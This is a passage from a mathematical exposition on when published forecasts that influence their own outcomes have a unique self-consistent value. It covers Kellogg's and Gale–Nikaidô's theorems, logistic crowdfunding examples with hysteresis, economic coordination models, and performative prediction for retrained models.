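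This condition is one-sided, because it limits how fast the outcome can rise but not how fast it can fall. A continuous self-defeating response therefore has exactly one self-consistent forecast, however strong it is. Suppose a road's chance of jamming is f(p) = s(−6(p − 0.5)), where s is the logistic function, s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Publishing 0% leads to a 95% chance of a jam, since everybody takes the road, and publishing 100% leads to a 5% chance. The steepness reaches 1.5 at the midpoint, but 50% is still the only accurate forecast. (Repeated revision doesn't find it. Starting from 60%, the forecasts swing further and further out until they alternate between about 93% and 7%. If the forecaster moves only halfway towards the outcome each time, they go to 48%, 51% and 50%.)

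The error bound survives in a one-sided form as well. If the slope of f is never more than M, with M below 1, then

|p − p*| ≤ |f(p) − p| / (1 − M).

If a forecast p is above the self-consistent forecast p*, the outcome f(p) is at most p* + M(p − p*), so the forecast misses by at least (1 − M)(p − p*). The same argument works for p below p*. When f never rises, M is 0, and the distance to the self-consistent forecast is at most the size of the miss. For the road, a forecast that turns out to be 3 points wrong is within 3 points of 50%, even though the influence is far steeper than the threshold.

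Even the one-sided condition is stricter than necessary, because a steep rise adds other accurate forecasts only if it takes the curve across the diagonal. Suppose depositors ignore every forecast up to 50%, but a forecast of 52% is enough to make everyone leave who ever would, which raises the bank's chance of failing from 6% to 46%. The curve has a slope of 20 between those two forecasts, but it stays below the diagonal, so 6% is the only accurate forecast.

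### Two rivals

The result for self-defeating responses doesn't extend to two events. Suppose two start-ups compete for the same investors, and a higher published forecast for one lowers the other's chance of success:

p₁ = s(−6(p₂ − 0.5)) and p₂ = s(−6(p₁ − 0.5)).

Each start-up's forecast can only lower the other's chances and doesn't affect its own. There are still three self-consistent lists of forecasts, about (0.93, 0.07), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.07, 0.93). Either start-up can be the favourite, or they can be evenly matched.

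This happens because two negative effects combine into a positive one. Raising the first start-up's forecast lowers the second's chances, so the second's forecast must fall to match, which raises the first's chances. Substituting one equation into the other gives a single equation for p₁, whose right-hand side rises with p₁. At p₁ = 0.5, the right-hand side has slope (−1.5) × (−1.5) = 2.25, steeper than the diagonal's slope of 1.

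With weaker rivalry there is only one solution. Cachon and Netessine discuss two shops that sell the same product, each of which stocks less when the other stocks more, because fewer disappointed customers then arrive from next door. In their formula, the slope of each shop's response is minus the probability that the other shop has run out, given that demand just matches the shop's own stock. This probability can't exceed 1, and as long as it is below 1, the product of the two slopes is also below 1 and the shops' response curves can cross only once.

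A ring with an odd number of rivals has only one self-consistent list of forecasts, however steep the effects are. If start-up A's forecast depresses only B, B's depresses only C, and C's depresses only A, then a change in A's forecast comes back to A with its sign reversed. Substituting the three equations into one another therefore gives a falling curve for A, which matches A's forecast at only one point.

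### Kellogg's theorem

When many events all affect one another, substitution becomes impractical, and a general condition has to use the whole table of influences. The response function F turns a list of forecast probabilities into the resulting probabilities of the events. Its derivative at a forecast p, written F′(p), is a table of slopes whose entry in row i and column j is the change in event i's probability per unit change in event j's forecast. The number 1 is an eigenvalue of F′(p) if a small change to the forecasts in some direction changes the events' probabilities by the same amounts.

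The mathematician R. B. Kellogg proved that ruling this out is almost enough. Kellogg (1976), in *Uniqueness in the Schauder fixed point theorem*, applied the result to a problem in physiology. Talman (1978), in *A Note on Kellogg's Uniqueness Theorem for Fixed Points*, gives the full statement, which for lists of forecasts amounts to this. Let D be the set of lists whose entries are all strictly between 0 and 1, and let F be continuous, with a continuous derivative on D. Suppose that

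- 1 is not an eigenvalue of F′(p) for any p in D, and
- no list on the boundary of D, where some entry is exactly 0 or 1, is self-consistent.

Then there is exactly one self-consistent list. The boundary condition holds automatically if no forecast can make any event impossible or certain.

The proof gives each solution a sign, +1 or −1, and adds the signs. For one event, the sign is +1 if the curve crosses the diagonal from above to below, and −1 if it crosses the other way. The curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it, so the total is always 1. For a list, the sign is that of the determinant of I − F′(p), where I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This determinant is zero exactly when 1 is an eigenvalue of F′(p). The total is again 1, which Talman, relaying a referee's remark, identifies as the crucial point of Kellogg's argument. If the determinant is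 never zero, it can't change sign within D, so every solution has the same sign. Since the signs add up to 1, there is only one solution.

For the two rival start-ups, the determinant is 1 minus the product of the two slopes. It is about 0.84 at each of the two lopsided solutions and −1.25 at (0.5, 0.5), so its signs are +1, +1 and −1, which add up to 1. The determinant passes through zero somewhere between these solutions, so Kellogg's eigenvalue condition fails.

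Knowing the determinant's sign at the solutions is enough. Hefti (2014), in *The relationship between stability and uniqueness in models*, applies a version of this to games. If the determinant is never zero at an equilibrium and the players' responses point inwards at the boundary, a game has a single equilibrium if and only if the determinant is positive at every equilibrium. This is less demanding than Kellogg's condition but harder to use, because a forecaster must know something about the solutions before finding them.

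### The Gale–Nikaidô conditions

The economist Paul Samuelson conjectured that a simple condition on determinants guarantees that a function never takes the same value twice. In *The Jacobian Matrix and Global Univalence of Mappings* (1965), David Gale and Hukukane Nikaidô gave a counterexample and proved that two stronger conditions do guarantee this, as *Differential and graphical approaches to multistability theory for chemical reaction networks* (2007) recounts. *Uniqueness criteria in multi-energy CT* (Bal and Terzioglu, 2020) states both conditions and uses them to check whether X-ray measurements can identify the materials inside an object.

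The function p − F(p) gives the amount by which each forecast exceeds its outcome. A list of forecasts p is self-consistent when every entry of p − F(p) is zero, so if no two lists give the same value of p − F(p), at most one list is self-consistent.

The condition for a closed rectangle, such as the set of all lists of separate probabilities, is that I − F′(p) is a P-matrix at every p. A P-matrix is a table for which the determinant is positive, and stays positive if any group of events is removed along with its rows and columns. For two events, this means that each event's response to its own forecast has a slope below 1, and that

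(slope of 1 on 2) × (slope of 2 on 1) < (1 − own slope of 1) × (1 − own slope of 2).

The rival start-ups fail the test at (0.5, 0.5), because the left side is 2.25 and the right side is 1. The ring of three passes everywhere, because each pair within it has a determinant of 1 and the determinant for all three is 1 plus the product of the sizes of the slopes.

Bal and Terzioglu give an equivalent description that makes the result easier to see. If the P-matrix condition holds, then for any two different lists, at least one event has a larger excess (forecast minus outcome) in the list that gives it the higher forecast. Its outcome rises by less than its forecast does, or falls. A self-consistent list has zero excess for every event, so the two lists can't both be self-consistent. This is the one-sided condition again, except that it only has to hold for one event in each comparison, and that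 event can differ between comparisons.

The permitted lists don't always form a rectangle. For example, the probabilities that a bank survives alone, merges or fails must add up to 1, so the permitted pairs of merger and failure probabilities form a triangle. Gale and Nikaidô's other condition works on any convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. It requires I − F′(p) to be positive quasi-definite. For forecasts, this means that if you multiply each event's change in outcome by the change in its forecast, the products add up to less than the sum of the squared forecast changes. In the merger example, if the two forecasts change by m and x, the products add up to 0.1m² + 0.2mx + 0.3x². That is never more than 0.2m² + 0.4x², which is less than m² + x², so the condition holds.

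Both conditions still guarantee a single self-consistent list after a shock adds a fixed amount to every outcome probability, because F′ stays the same. They also allow solutions at the boundary, which Kellogg's theorem excludes. Bal and Terzioglu note that standard iterative methods converge to the solution when the table is quasi-definite, but they know of no algorithm guaranteed to find it when the table is only a P-matrix.

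Later mathematicians relaxed the P-matrix condition. Gowda and Ravindran (2000), in *Algebraic Univalence Theorems for Nonsmooth Functions*, describe a version in which the table needs to be a P-matrix only on the boundary of the rectangle, as long as its determinant is positive inside. They also extend the results to functions with corners, such as the response of depositors who start to leave at exactly 10%.

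### Choosing a different distance

A response can be a contraction in one distance and not in another, as with the three banks that all depended on the largest bank's forecast. Hefti describes two tests that use the sizes of the slopes and ignore their signs. If the sizes in each row of the table add up to less than 1, the response is a contraction when distance is the largest gap for any one event. If the sizes in each column add up to less than 1, it is a contraction when distance is the sum of the gaps. A row's total is the influence of all the forecasts on one event, and a column's total is the influence of one forecast on all the events. Hefti applies these tests at an equilibrium, where passing either one shows that nearby revisions converge. If one of the tests holds at every list, with all the totals below a single limit that is less than 1, Banach's theorem applies to the whole set.

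For straight-line responses, a small enough range guarantees uniqueness. Suppose every combination of forecasts is permitted, and event i's probability is a constant plus a weighted sum of the forecasts. The gap between the event's highest and lowest possible probabilities is then the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which is the row sum. If this gap is below 1 for every event, the row test guarantees exactly one self-consistent list, however many events there are. A small range can fail to guarantee uniqueness only when responses bend or jump.

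Sometimes neither test works, but a weighted distance does. Suppose the invented bank, with its response 0.06 + 0.4p, has a small neighbour whose depositors watch only the large bank's forecast. The small bank's chance of failing rises from 5% to 45% as the large bank's forecast goes from 10% to 12%, a slope of 20. If we divide gaps in the small bank's forecast by 100 and define distance as the larger of the two banks' gaps, the slope of 20 becomes 0.2. The response is then a contraction with L = 0.4. Its unique solution is a forecast of 10% for the large bank and 5% for the small one. The weighting weakens the error bound, because a distance of 1 point now allows an error of 100 points in the small bank's forecast.

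Hefti proves that, near a solution, some distance of this general kind makes the response a contraction exactly when every eigenvalue of F′ has absolute value below 1. Kellogg's condition only requires that 1 not be an eigenvalue. The congested road has a slope of −1.5 at its solution, so it satisfies Kellogg's condition, but no distance makes its response a contraction. If one did, repeated revision would settle down, and it doesn't.

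The choice of distance also affects how hard the stable model is to find. Anagnostides and colleagues measure distance by the largest gap and consider retraining that brings every pair of models closer together, but not necessarily by any fixed factor. They show that finding the stable model to very high precision can then be as hard as solving simple stochastic games, a long-standing open problem in complexity theory.

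## What happens when the influence passes the threshold?

Once the steepness of a response exceeds 1, Banach's theorem no longer guarantees a single self-consistent forecast, but others may not appear immediately. For one event with a smooth response function (a curve without jumps or corners), the slope reveals much about when they do.

### What the slope proves

If two different forecasts, p and q, are both self-consistent, then f has slope exactly 1 somewhere between them. The gap f(x) − x is zero at both p and q, because each forecast equals the outcome it produces. If the gap is zero all the way between them, f has slope 1 throughout. Otherwise, the gap has a highest or lowest value somewhere in between, and its slope there, f′ − 1, is zero, so f′ = 1.

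A smooth response whose slope never reaches 1 therefore has at most one self-consistent forecast. A steeper slope doesn't guarantee a second one, as in the example of the bank whose depositors all leave between forecasts of 50% and 52%.

A slope above 1 at a self-consistent forecast guarantees at least two others. Suppose f(r) = r for some r strictly between 0 and 1, and f′(r) > 1. Just to the right of r, the curve is above the diagonal because the outcome rises faster than the forecast. The curve can't be above the diagonal at 1, because f(1) is a probability and can't exceed 1, so it must meet the diagonal again to the right of r. Similarly, the curve is below the diagonal just to the left of r but can't be below it at 0, because f(0) can't be negative, so it must also meet the diagonal to the left of r.

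This proof depends on the bounds of 0 and 1. If announcing an inflation rate of x% made the actual rate (2x − 2)%, the slope would be 2 everywhere, and 2% would still be the only accurate forecast.

### The logistic response

Suppose a crowdfunding site publishes the probability that each campaign will reach its target. People are keener to pledge to a campaign that they expect to succeed, so the response is self-fulfilling. A simple model of it is

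f(p) = s(a + k(p − ½)),

where s is again the logistic function. The number k sets how strongly backers respond to the forecast. The number a is the tilt, which measures how far a campaign leans towards success or failure when the forecast is a neutral one half. A forecast of 50% leads to a success probability of s(a), which is 50% if a = 0 and 55% if a = 0.2.

The slope of this curve is k f(p)(1 − f(p)). Its maximum is k/4, where f(p) = ½, so the maximum slope reaches 1 at k = 4.

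When a = 0, a forecast of 50% is always self-consistent, and the slope there is k/4. It is the only self-consistent forecast when k is 4 or less. When k is above 4, the slope at 50% is above 1, so there must be others, and they move away from 50% quickly as k increases. At k = 4.4, the self-consistent forecasts are about 25%, 50% and 75%, and at k = 6 they are about 7%, 50% and 93%.

There are never more than three self-consistent forecasts. The slope of f equals 1 only where f(p)(1 − f(p)) = 1/k, which happens at two values of p at most. The slope must equal 1 somewhere between any two neighbouring self-consistent forecasts, so having four of them would require at least three such points.

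At k = 6, the 50% forecast is accurate but unstable. If the site starts from 51% and keeps revising its forecast to match the resulting success rate, it reaches 85% after ten revisions and settles at 93%. From 49%, it settles at 7%. Near 50%, each revision multiplies the distance from 50% by about 1.5, the slope there. At 7% and 93%, the slope is only 0.39, so revisions bring nearby forecasts closer. A self-consistent forecast is stable if revisions from nearby starting points lead back to it, and the set of starting points that lead to it is its basin of attraction. The 50% forecast is the border between the basins of the other two.

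### Tilted events

Campaigns that lean one way need a steeper response before several forecasts become accurate. As k rises, two new solutions appear together at the moment when the curve first touches the diagonal. At the touching point the slope is 1, so kp(1 − p) = 1. For a campaign that leans towards success, the solution of this equation that matters is the lower one,

p = (1 − u)/2, where u = √(1 − 4/k).

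The forecast must also be self-consistent. Since s(x) = p exactly when x = ln(p/(1 − p)), this requires

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + k(p − ½).

Substituting for p and rearranging gives the tilt at which the curve touches the diagonal:

a = ku/2 − ln((1 + u)/(1 − u)).

There are three self-consistent forecasts if the size of the tilt is less than this amount, and one if it is greater. For a = 0.2, the new solutions appear at k ≈ 5.2, when the largest slope is 1.3. For a = 1, where a neutral forecast leads to a 73% chance of success, they appear at k ≈ 7.8, when the largest slope is almost 2. For events that lean clearly one way, the largest slope can therefore exceed the threshold of 1 and still leave only one self-consistent forecast.

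### Why the slope at today's forecast proves little

The table follows a campaign with a tilt of 0.2 as backers respond more strongly to the forecast.

| k | Largest slope anywhere | Self-consistent forecasts | Slope at the highest one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 60% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 67% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 81% | 0.63 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 90% | 0.45 |
| 5.2 | 1.30 | 24%, 28%, 91% | 0.42 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 10%, 40%, 95% | 0.30 |

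Suppose the site makes small revisions to keep its forecast accurate as k increases. The published figure climbs smoothly from 60% to 95%. It does nothing unusual at k = 5.2, when two other accurate forecasts appear on either side of 26%, more than 60 points below it.

The slope at the published forecast gives no warning either. It peaks at about 0.68 when k is near 3.4, then falls to 0.42 by the time the new solutions appear. If the site measured its influence by publishing slightly higher or lower figures for some campaigns, it would find less influence at k = 5.2 than at k = 3. The multiplier, which measures how much a small shock moves the self-consistent forecast, would have fallen from about 3 to 1.7. The site might conclude that its forecasts mattered less and less, even though a forecast of 24% would by then have been just as accurate as the 91% it was publishing.

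The measured slope falls because the logistic curve flattens towards 0 and 1. Among campaigns that are 91% likely to succeed, few are borderline enough for a slightly different forecast to change the outcome. The response is steepest for forecasts near 46%, which the site never publishes.

A low slope at today's forecast therefore doesn't prove that the forecast is the only self-consistent one. It shows only that the forecast is stable, which is to be expected if the site finds its forecasts by repeated revision. Revision moves away from any self-consistent forecast where the slope is above 1, so the site will almost never publish the one forecast whose slope would prove that there are others.

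Symmetric events (a = 0) are an exception. The curve is steepest at the 50% forecast, so its slope there reaches 1 just as the new solutions appear.

Publishing a very different forecast would be a more informative test. If the site publishes a forecast q well below today's accurate one, and the success rate turns out to be even lower than q, then the curve is below the diagonal at q. Since the curve can't be below the diagonal at zero, there must be another self-consistent forecast between 0 and q. At k = 6, for example, publishing 20% leads to a success rate of 16.8%. With 1,000 campaigns, the standard error would be about 1.2 points, so the 3.2-point shortfall would probably be detectable. But the test would harm the campaigns, since only about 170 would reach their targets, compared with about 950 at the 95% forecast.

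This test also fails close to the threshold. At k = 5.2, the success rate falls short of the forecast only for forecasts between 24% and 28%, and never by more than 0.04 points. At k = 5, the curve stays just above the diagonal in that range. A forecast of 27% is off by less than a point, although the only self-consistent forecast is 90%. If the site started from a forecast of zero and revised it repeatedly, it would take about 25 revisions to get past 50%, most of them in the twenties and thirties. Someone who watched these revisions might suspect that the curve nearly touches the diagonal, but the forecast of 90% alone would give no reason to suspect it.

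### Jumps that are hard to reverse

The tilt can also change while k stays at 6. Suppose the site publishes one forecast for a whole category of campaigns, such as board games, and the category's reputation slowly improves. Each month the site starts from last month's forecast and revises it until it is accurate.

When the tilt is a = −0.6, the only self-consistent forecast is about 3%. As the tilt rises, the forecast rises to 7% at a = 0, 10% at a = 0.2, 18% at a = 0.4 and 21% at a ≈ 0.415, where the curve is about to lift off the diagonal. If the tilt rises any further, no forecast near 21% is accurate, and repeated revision carries the published figure up to 96%. Between a = 0.41 and a = 0.42, the accurate forecast that the site reaches changes from 19% to 96%, although the success rate after a neutral forecast changes by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

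If the category's reputation then worsens again, the high forecast stays accurate until the tilt has fallen to −0.415, well below the 0.415 at which the forecast jumped up. By then the forecast has slipped to 79%, and any further decline in the tilt drops it to 4%. When the tilt is between −0.415 and 0.415, the forecast the site publishes depends on the tilt's earlier values. Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis.

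Reversing a jump therefore takes much more than undoing the change that caused it. The first jump happens when a neutral forecast would lead to a success rate of about 60%, and the jump back happens only when that rate drops to about 40%.

There are some warning signs before a forecast vanishes. At k = 6, the slope at the low forecast is 0.39 when a = 0, 0.65 when a = 0.3 and 0.87 when a = 0.4, and it approaches 1 as the jump gets near. The multiplier grows from 1.6 to 2.9 to 7.6, so small pieces of news about the category move the forecast more and more. Measurements at today's forecast can therefore show that it is close to disappearing, but not that another self-consistent forecast has appeared elsewhere.

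The site could avoid these particular jumps by working out the whole curve each month and choosing among the accurate forecasts by some other rule. It can't avoid jumps altogether. Each forecast p is self-consistent at exactly one tilt,

a = ln(p/(1 − p)) − k(p − ½),

and at k = 6 this tilt rises with p up to p = 0.21, falls until p = 0.79 and then rises again. A forecast that moved smoothly from 3% to 97% would have to pass through the middle stretch, where higher forecasts are accurate only at lower tilts. While the tilt is rising, no rule can do that, so every rule has to skip part of the range. The rule only decides at which tilt the jump happens.

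### The start-up's three accurate forecasts

The logistic curve is symmetrical, and other responses can put their self-consistent forecasts in less regular places. In the start-up example from Heitzig, the accurate forecasts are 10%, 80% and 90%. Heitzig builds the response by adding a correction to the forecast:

f(p) = p + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(αp + β),

with α = −25/12 and β = −25/36. The correction is zero at exactly the three accurate forecasts. The last factor makes f rise throughout and keeps it between 0.05 and 0.95.

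The slopes at the three solutions, 10%, 80% and 90%, are about 0.49, 1.17 and 0.79. The forecasts of 10% and 90% are therefore stable, and repeated revision moves any forecast below 80% toward 10% and any forecast above it toward 90%. The founder's baseline chance of success is 40%, so repeated revision lowers the forecast to 31%, then 23%, and eventually 10%.

If she measured the slope at 10%, she would find that each extra point in the forecast adds only about half a point to her chances. She could reasonably infer that the oracle has little influence on investors, yet a forecast of 90% would be accurate too. The response is never very steep. Its slope peaks at about 1.33, near a forecast of 66%, which is close to the largest slope the tilted campaign had when it gained its extra forecasts.

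The optimistic forecast is also fragile. Between 80% and 90%, the curve is above the diagonal by less than half a point. If bad news lowered the founder's chances by half a point at every forecast, both optimistic solutions would disappear, and the only accurate forecast would be about 9%. The multiplier at 90% is about 5, which would imply a fall of only 2.5 points. It fails here because it assumes that the curve continues in a straight line, but the lowered curve bends away before it reaches the diagonal.

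The pessimistic forecast is much sturdier, because the curve is up to 9 points below the diagonal between 10% and 80%. Good news would have to raise the outcome by about that much near a forecast of 41% before the low forecast vanished. The founder could thus fall from 90% to 9% because of a small setback, and then need a large improvement to return. (Heitzig's own response to the multiplicity is to have the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of picking one.)

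### The same threshold in economics

Economists studying how people respond to one another found the same conditions on slopes. *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* (Cooper and John, 1988) examines how an economy could get stuck with low output when nobody has made a mistake. Each person chooses how much effort to make, and their best choice depends on everyone else's effort. Others' effort takes the place of the forecast, and the best reply to it takes the place of the outcome. In an equilibrium where everyone makes the same effort, the best reply to that effort is to match it.

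Cooper and John show that there can be several such equilibria only if the best reply rises with others' effort and has a slope of at least 1 somewhere. They add that these conditions aren't sufficient. A slope above 1 at an equilibrium is sufficient, and that equilibrium is unstable. These are the two results proved above, with effort in place of probability.

Cooper and John also compare how well off people are in each equilibrium. If everybody benefits from other people's effort, everybody prefers the equilibrium with the most effort, but in a low-effort equilibrium nobody gains by working harder alone. They call this a coordination failure. Something similar can happen with forecasts. If all the backers of a campaign want it to succeed, a forecast of 95% would be better for all of them than one of 10%, but the site's record of accuracy gives it no reason to prefer one to the other.

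In the most extreme case, the reply runs along the diagonal. Cooper and John take an example from the economist John Bryant, in which output depends on whoever makes the least effort. Each person then matches the others exactly, up to some limit, so every level of effort up to that limit is an equilibrium. Similarly, if people made any forecast within a range come true, every forecast in that range would be accurate. Glaeser and Scheinkman prove in *Non-Market Interactions* that such ranges are exceptional, because the equilibria are almost always separate points when people's circumstances vary. The proof doesn't show how far apart those points are.

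The closest relative of the logistic response is the model in Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*. Each person chooses between two actions, numbered −1 and +1, and likes to do what others do. The average choice m in a large population must satisfy

m = tanh(bh + bJm),

where h is the average person's private preference for +1, J is the strength of the desire to conform, and b is larger when people's private tastes vary less. There is only one solution if bJ is at most 1. With bJ above 1, there are three if h is close enough to zero.

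This is the logistic equation in different units. If a share p of the population chooses +1, the average choice is m = 2p − 1. Since 2s(x) − 1 = tanh(x/2), the condition p = s(a + k(p − ½)) becomes

m = tanh(a/2 + (k/4)m).

So bJ corresponds to k/4, the largest slope, and bh corresponds to half the tilt. The condition bJ ≤ 1 is therefore the same as k ≤ 4. In Brock and Durlauf's model, people act on a shared expectation of what the others will do, which has to turn out right, and nobody publishes a forecast. A published forecast that everybody believes would have the same effect as the shared expectation.

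Their model also explains why the crowd's diversity matters. Glaeser and Scheinkman, who generalise it, show that the slope at an equilibrium is the product of how strongly the average choice affects each person's preference and how many people are close to indifferent between the two actions. For an evenly balanced choice, halving the spread of people's tastes doubles the number near indifference, and so doubles the slope. A sufficiently uniform crowd therefore always has several equilibria in that case, even if each member cares only a little about what the others do, whereas a sufficiently varied crowd has one. Glaeser and Scheinkman conclude that multiple equilibria become more likely when people sort themselves into groups with similar tastes. A crowdfunding site that showed each campaign only to such a group could also pass the threshold, even if nobody trusted its forecasts more.

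They also show that if the slope is below 1 at every equilibrium of this model, there is only one. Checking the slope only at the equilibrium a population is in therefore isn't enough to show that there are no others.

For choices that vary by degree, such as how many years to stay in school, Glaeser and Scheinkman call their condition moderate social influence. It holds if a person's incentive to do slightly more depends less on how much their peers do than on how much they already do. Each person's response to their peers' average then has a slope between −1 and 1, which guarantees a single equilibrium.

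Glaeser and Scheinkman also find a limit to Cooper and John's claim that several equilibria require people to imitate one another. They consider two groups whose members all want to differ from the average of the other group. If this wish is strong enough, there are at least three equilibria, one in which both groups behave alike and two in which one group does more than the other. The two rival start-ups had three self-consistent lists of forecasts for the same reason. Cooper and John's claim holds when everybody does the same thing, which corresponds to a single forecast.

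Real crowds are finite, but strictly speaking, only an infinite crowd has a smooth response curve. Horst and Scheinkman (2006), in *Equilibria in systems of social interactions*, prove existence and uniqueness results for infinitely many people who respond both to their neighbours and to the population as a whole. Their 2009 paper, *A limit theorem for systems of social interactions*, shows that the equilibria of finite populations approach the infinite population's only equilibrium as the numbers grow, provided that people's influence on one another is not too strong and the pattern of influence is the same everywhere.

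Some evidence suggests that social influence can pass the threshold in practice. Bisin, Moro and Topa (2011), in *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria*, fitted a model of this kind to data on teenage smoking. They found strong influence within schools and among friends, and their estimates often allowed several equilibria. Which equilibrium the pupils were in accounted for about 15% of the smoking observed. Surprisingly, the influence of other students lowered smoking by about 70% compared with what the model predicts without it.

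These figures depend on the model being right, and a large multiplier with one equilibrium can produce similar data. The teenagers were also responding to what they could see their friends and schoolmates doing every day. A published forecast would have a comparable effect only if people trusted it about as much as the teenagers trusted what they saw.

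## Does the threshold hold for models retrained on the outcomes they influence?

A lender that scores thousands of applicants fits a statistical model to the records of past borrowers, and the model's parameters (numbers such as the weight on income or on existing debt) determine every forecast. If the lender charges risky-looking applicants more interest, and the extra interest causes some of them to default, next year's records depend on this year's parameters. Lenders usually retrain the model on the new records, which changes the forecasts and therefore the records that follow. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when this process settles on a single model.

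### Retraining as a response function

Write θ for the list of parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model with those parameters. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model predicts one record z, such as an applicant's details and whether they repaid. Retraining replaces θ with

G(θ) = the parameters φ that minimise the average of ℓ(z; φ) over records z from D(θ).

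The retraining map G corresponds to f for a single forecast. A model θ is stable if G(θ) = θ, so that retraining returns the same model. Like f, D must not change over time, so using the same model in two different years must produce the same distribution of data.

Three numbers control how far apart two retrained models can be.

- The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the parameters change: W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖. Here W is the earth mover's distance and ‖θ − θ′‖ is the straight-line distance between the two lists of parameters.
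- Strong convexity, γ, is a minimum curvature for the loss. With one parameter, it means that the slope of the loss rises by at least γ for each unit increase in θ. In general, ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′)·(θ − θ′) + (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖², where the gradient ∇ℓ lists the loss's slope in each parameter.
- Joint smoothness, β, limits how fast the gradient changes. It changes by at most β per unit change in the parameters, and by at most β per unit change in the record: ‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β‖z − z′‖.

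### Why retraining contracts

Suppose the lender could use either θ or θ′, which retraining would turn into G and G′ respectively. With a single parameter, the proof compares two slopes at G′.

The average loss on the data from θ has zero slope at its minimum, G. That slope changes by at least γ per unit, so its size at G′ is at least γ|G − G′|. The average loss on the data from θ′ has its minimum at G′, so its slope there is zero. The two slopes at G′ therefore differ by at least γ|G − G′|.

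They can't differ by much, however, because both are averages of the same quantity, the slope of ℓ(z; G′), over two nearby distributions. Turning one distribution into the other means moving probability an average distance of at most ε|θ − θ′|, and the slope changes by at most β for each unit of that distance. So the two averages differ by at most εβ|θ − θ′|. Putting the two limits together gives

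|G(θ) − G(θ′)| ≤ (εβ/γ) |θ − θ′|.

With many parameters, the same argument works for the slopes in the direction from G′ to G.

If ε is below γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is below 1, so Banach's theorem guarantees exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds bring the model at least a thousand times closer.

The proof uses the limit on how the gradient changes with the data, but not the limit on how it changes with the parameters. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) states the theorem with the data limit alone, and β denotes that limit from here on.

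A lender can't get below the threshold by changing units. If it wrote a parameter as a percentage instead of a fraction, the parameter's values would be 100 times larger and ε 100 times smaller. But γ would shrink by a factor of 10,000 and β by a factor of 100, so the threshold, γ/β, would also be 100 times smaller. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about rescaling in general.

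### The single forecast again

Suppose the model has only one parameter, the forecast p for a single kind of event, and the loss is (y − p)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Changing the forecast from p to q moves a probability of |f(p) − f(q)| from one outcome to the other, a distance of 1, so the earth mover's distance is |f(p) − f(q)| and ε is the steepness L. The slope of the loss is 2(p − y), which changes by 2 for each unit of p or y, so γ and β are both 2. The condition ε < γ/β then becomes L < 1, as before. Retraining is the same as revising the forecast by hand, because the constant forecast with the lowest average squared loss is the average outcome, f(p).

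Changing the loss function can change the threshold γ/β without changing the stable models. The lender could instead use the logarithmic loss, which is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Its average is also lowest when the forecast equals the event's probability, so G is still f. But if forecasts range from 10% to 90%, γ is about 1.2 and β is about 11, so the theorem applies only when ε is below 1/9. A response with a steepness of 0.5 still has exactly one stable model, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this under the logarithmic loss.

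### The biased coin

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues illustrate stability with a coin whose bias depends on a feature X, equal to +1 or −1, and on the model's own forecast. The model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the actual probability is ½ + μX + εθX. Here μ is the feature's real effect and ε is the influence of the forecast. With squared loss, retraining gives G(θ) = μ + εθ, so the only stable parameter is

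θ = μ/(1 − ε).

With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, the right forecast for X = +1 would be 70% if the model had no influence. Retraining from there gives 75%, 76.25% and 76.56%, approaching the stable forecast of 76.7%. The multiplier from the single-forecast case, 1/(1 − ε), applies here to the feature's effect.

The model with the lowest loss on the data it causes, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call performatively optimal, differs from the stable model. It has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.4 in this example, and forecasts 90% for a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The forecast is too high, but it pushes the coin further from 50% than the stable model does, which makes the outcome easier to predict. Its average squared loss is 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable model. Retraining wouldn't find this model, because each round treats the latest data as fixed.

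### When the loss is a straight line

Weak influence does not guarantee a single self-consistent model if the loss has no curvature. Suppose a fund chooses a position θ between −1 (the largest bet it can make that a price will fall) and 1 (the largest bet it can make that it will rise). Its loss is −yθ, where y is the price change. The fund's trades push the price slightly in the direction of its bet, so that y = εθ.

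If the fund bets fully on a rise, the price rises a little, which makes betting fully on a rise the best position. The same is true of a fall. At θ = 0 the price doesn't move, so no position is better than any other. All three positions are stable, however small ε is. As with the hospital's cut-off, a tiny change in the data can move the best choice from one extreme to the other.

If the fund's trades pushed the price the other way, θ = 0 would be the only stable position, but a fund that started anywhere else would swing between 1 and −1 forever as it retrained. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues use an equivalent example to show that retraining can fail even when the influence is arbitrarily weak.

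Both problems disappear if the fund also pays a cost of (γ/2)θ², which grows with the size of its position. Its best position is then y/γ, up to the limits of −1 and 1. Zero is the only stable position whenever ε is below γ, and retraining leads to it. Machine-learning engineers often add such a penalty, called regularisation, to a loss.

The penalty can also remove the accurate models. In the crowdfunding example with a tilt of 0.2 and k = 6, forecasts of 10%, 40% and 95% are all self-consistent. Suppose the site adds a penalty for moving away from 50%, with the same weight as the squared loss. Retraining then moves the forecast to halfway between 50% and the success rate, which halves the steepness from 1.5 to 0.75. The only stable model now forecasts 59% for campaigns that succeed 67% of the time. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that regularising until the factor falls below 1 may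 eliminate the equilibria that matter.

### Above the threshold

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give an example in which strong influence leaves uniqueness intact. The data always take the single value z = 1 + εθ, and the loss is −βzθ + (γ/2)θ². Retraining gives G(θ) = (β/γ)(1 + εθ), so the stable model is

θ = (β/γ) / (1 − εβ/γ).

There is exactly one stable model at every ε except ε = γ/β, where there is none. In the table, β = γ, so the threshold is 1, and retraining starts from zero.

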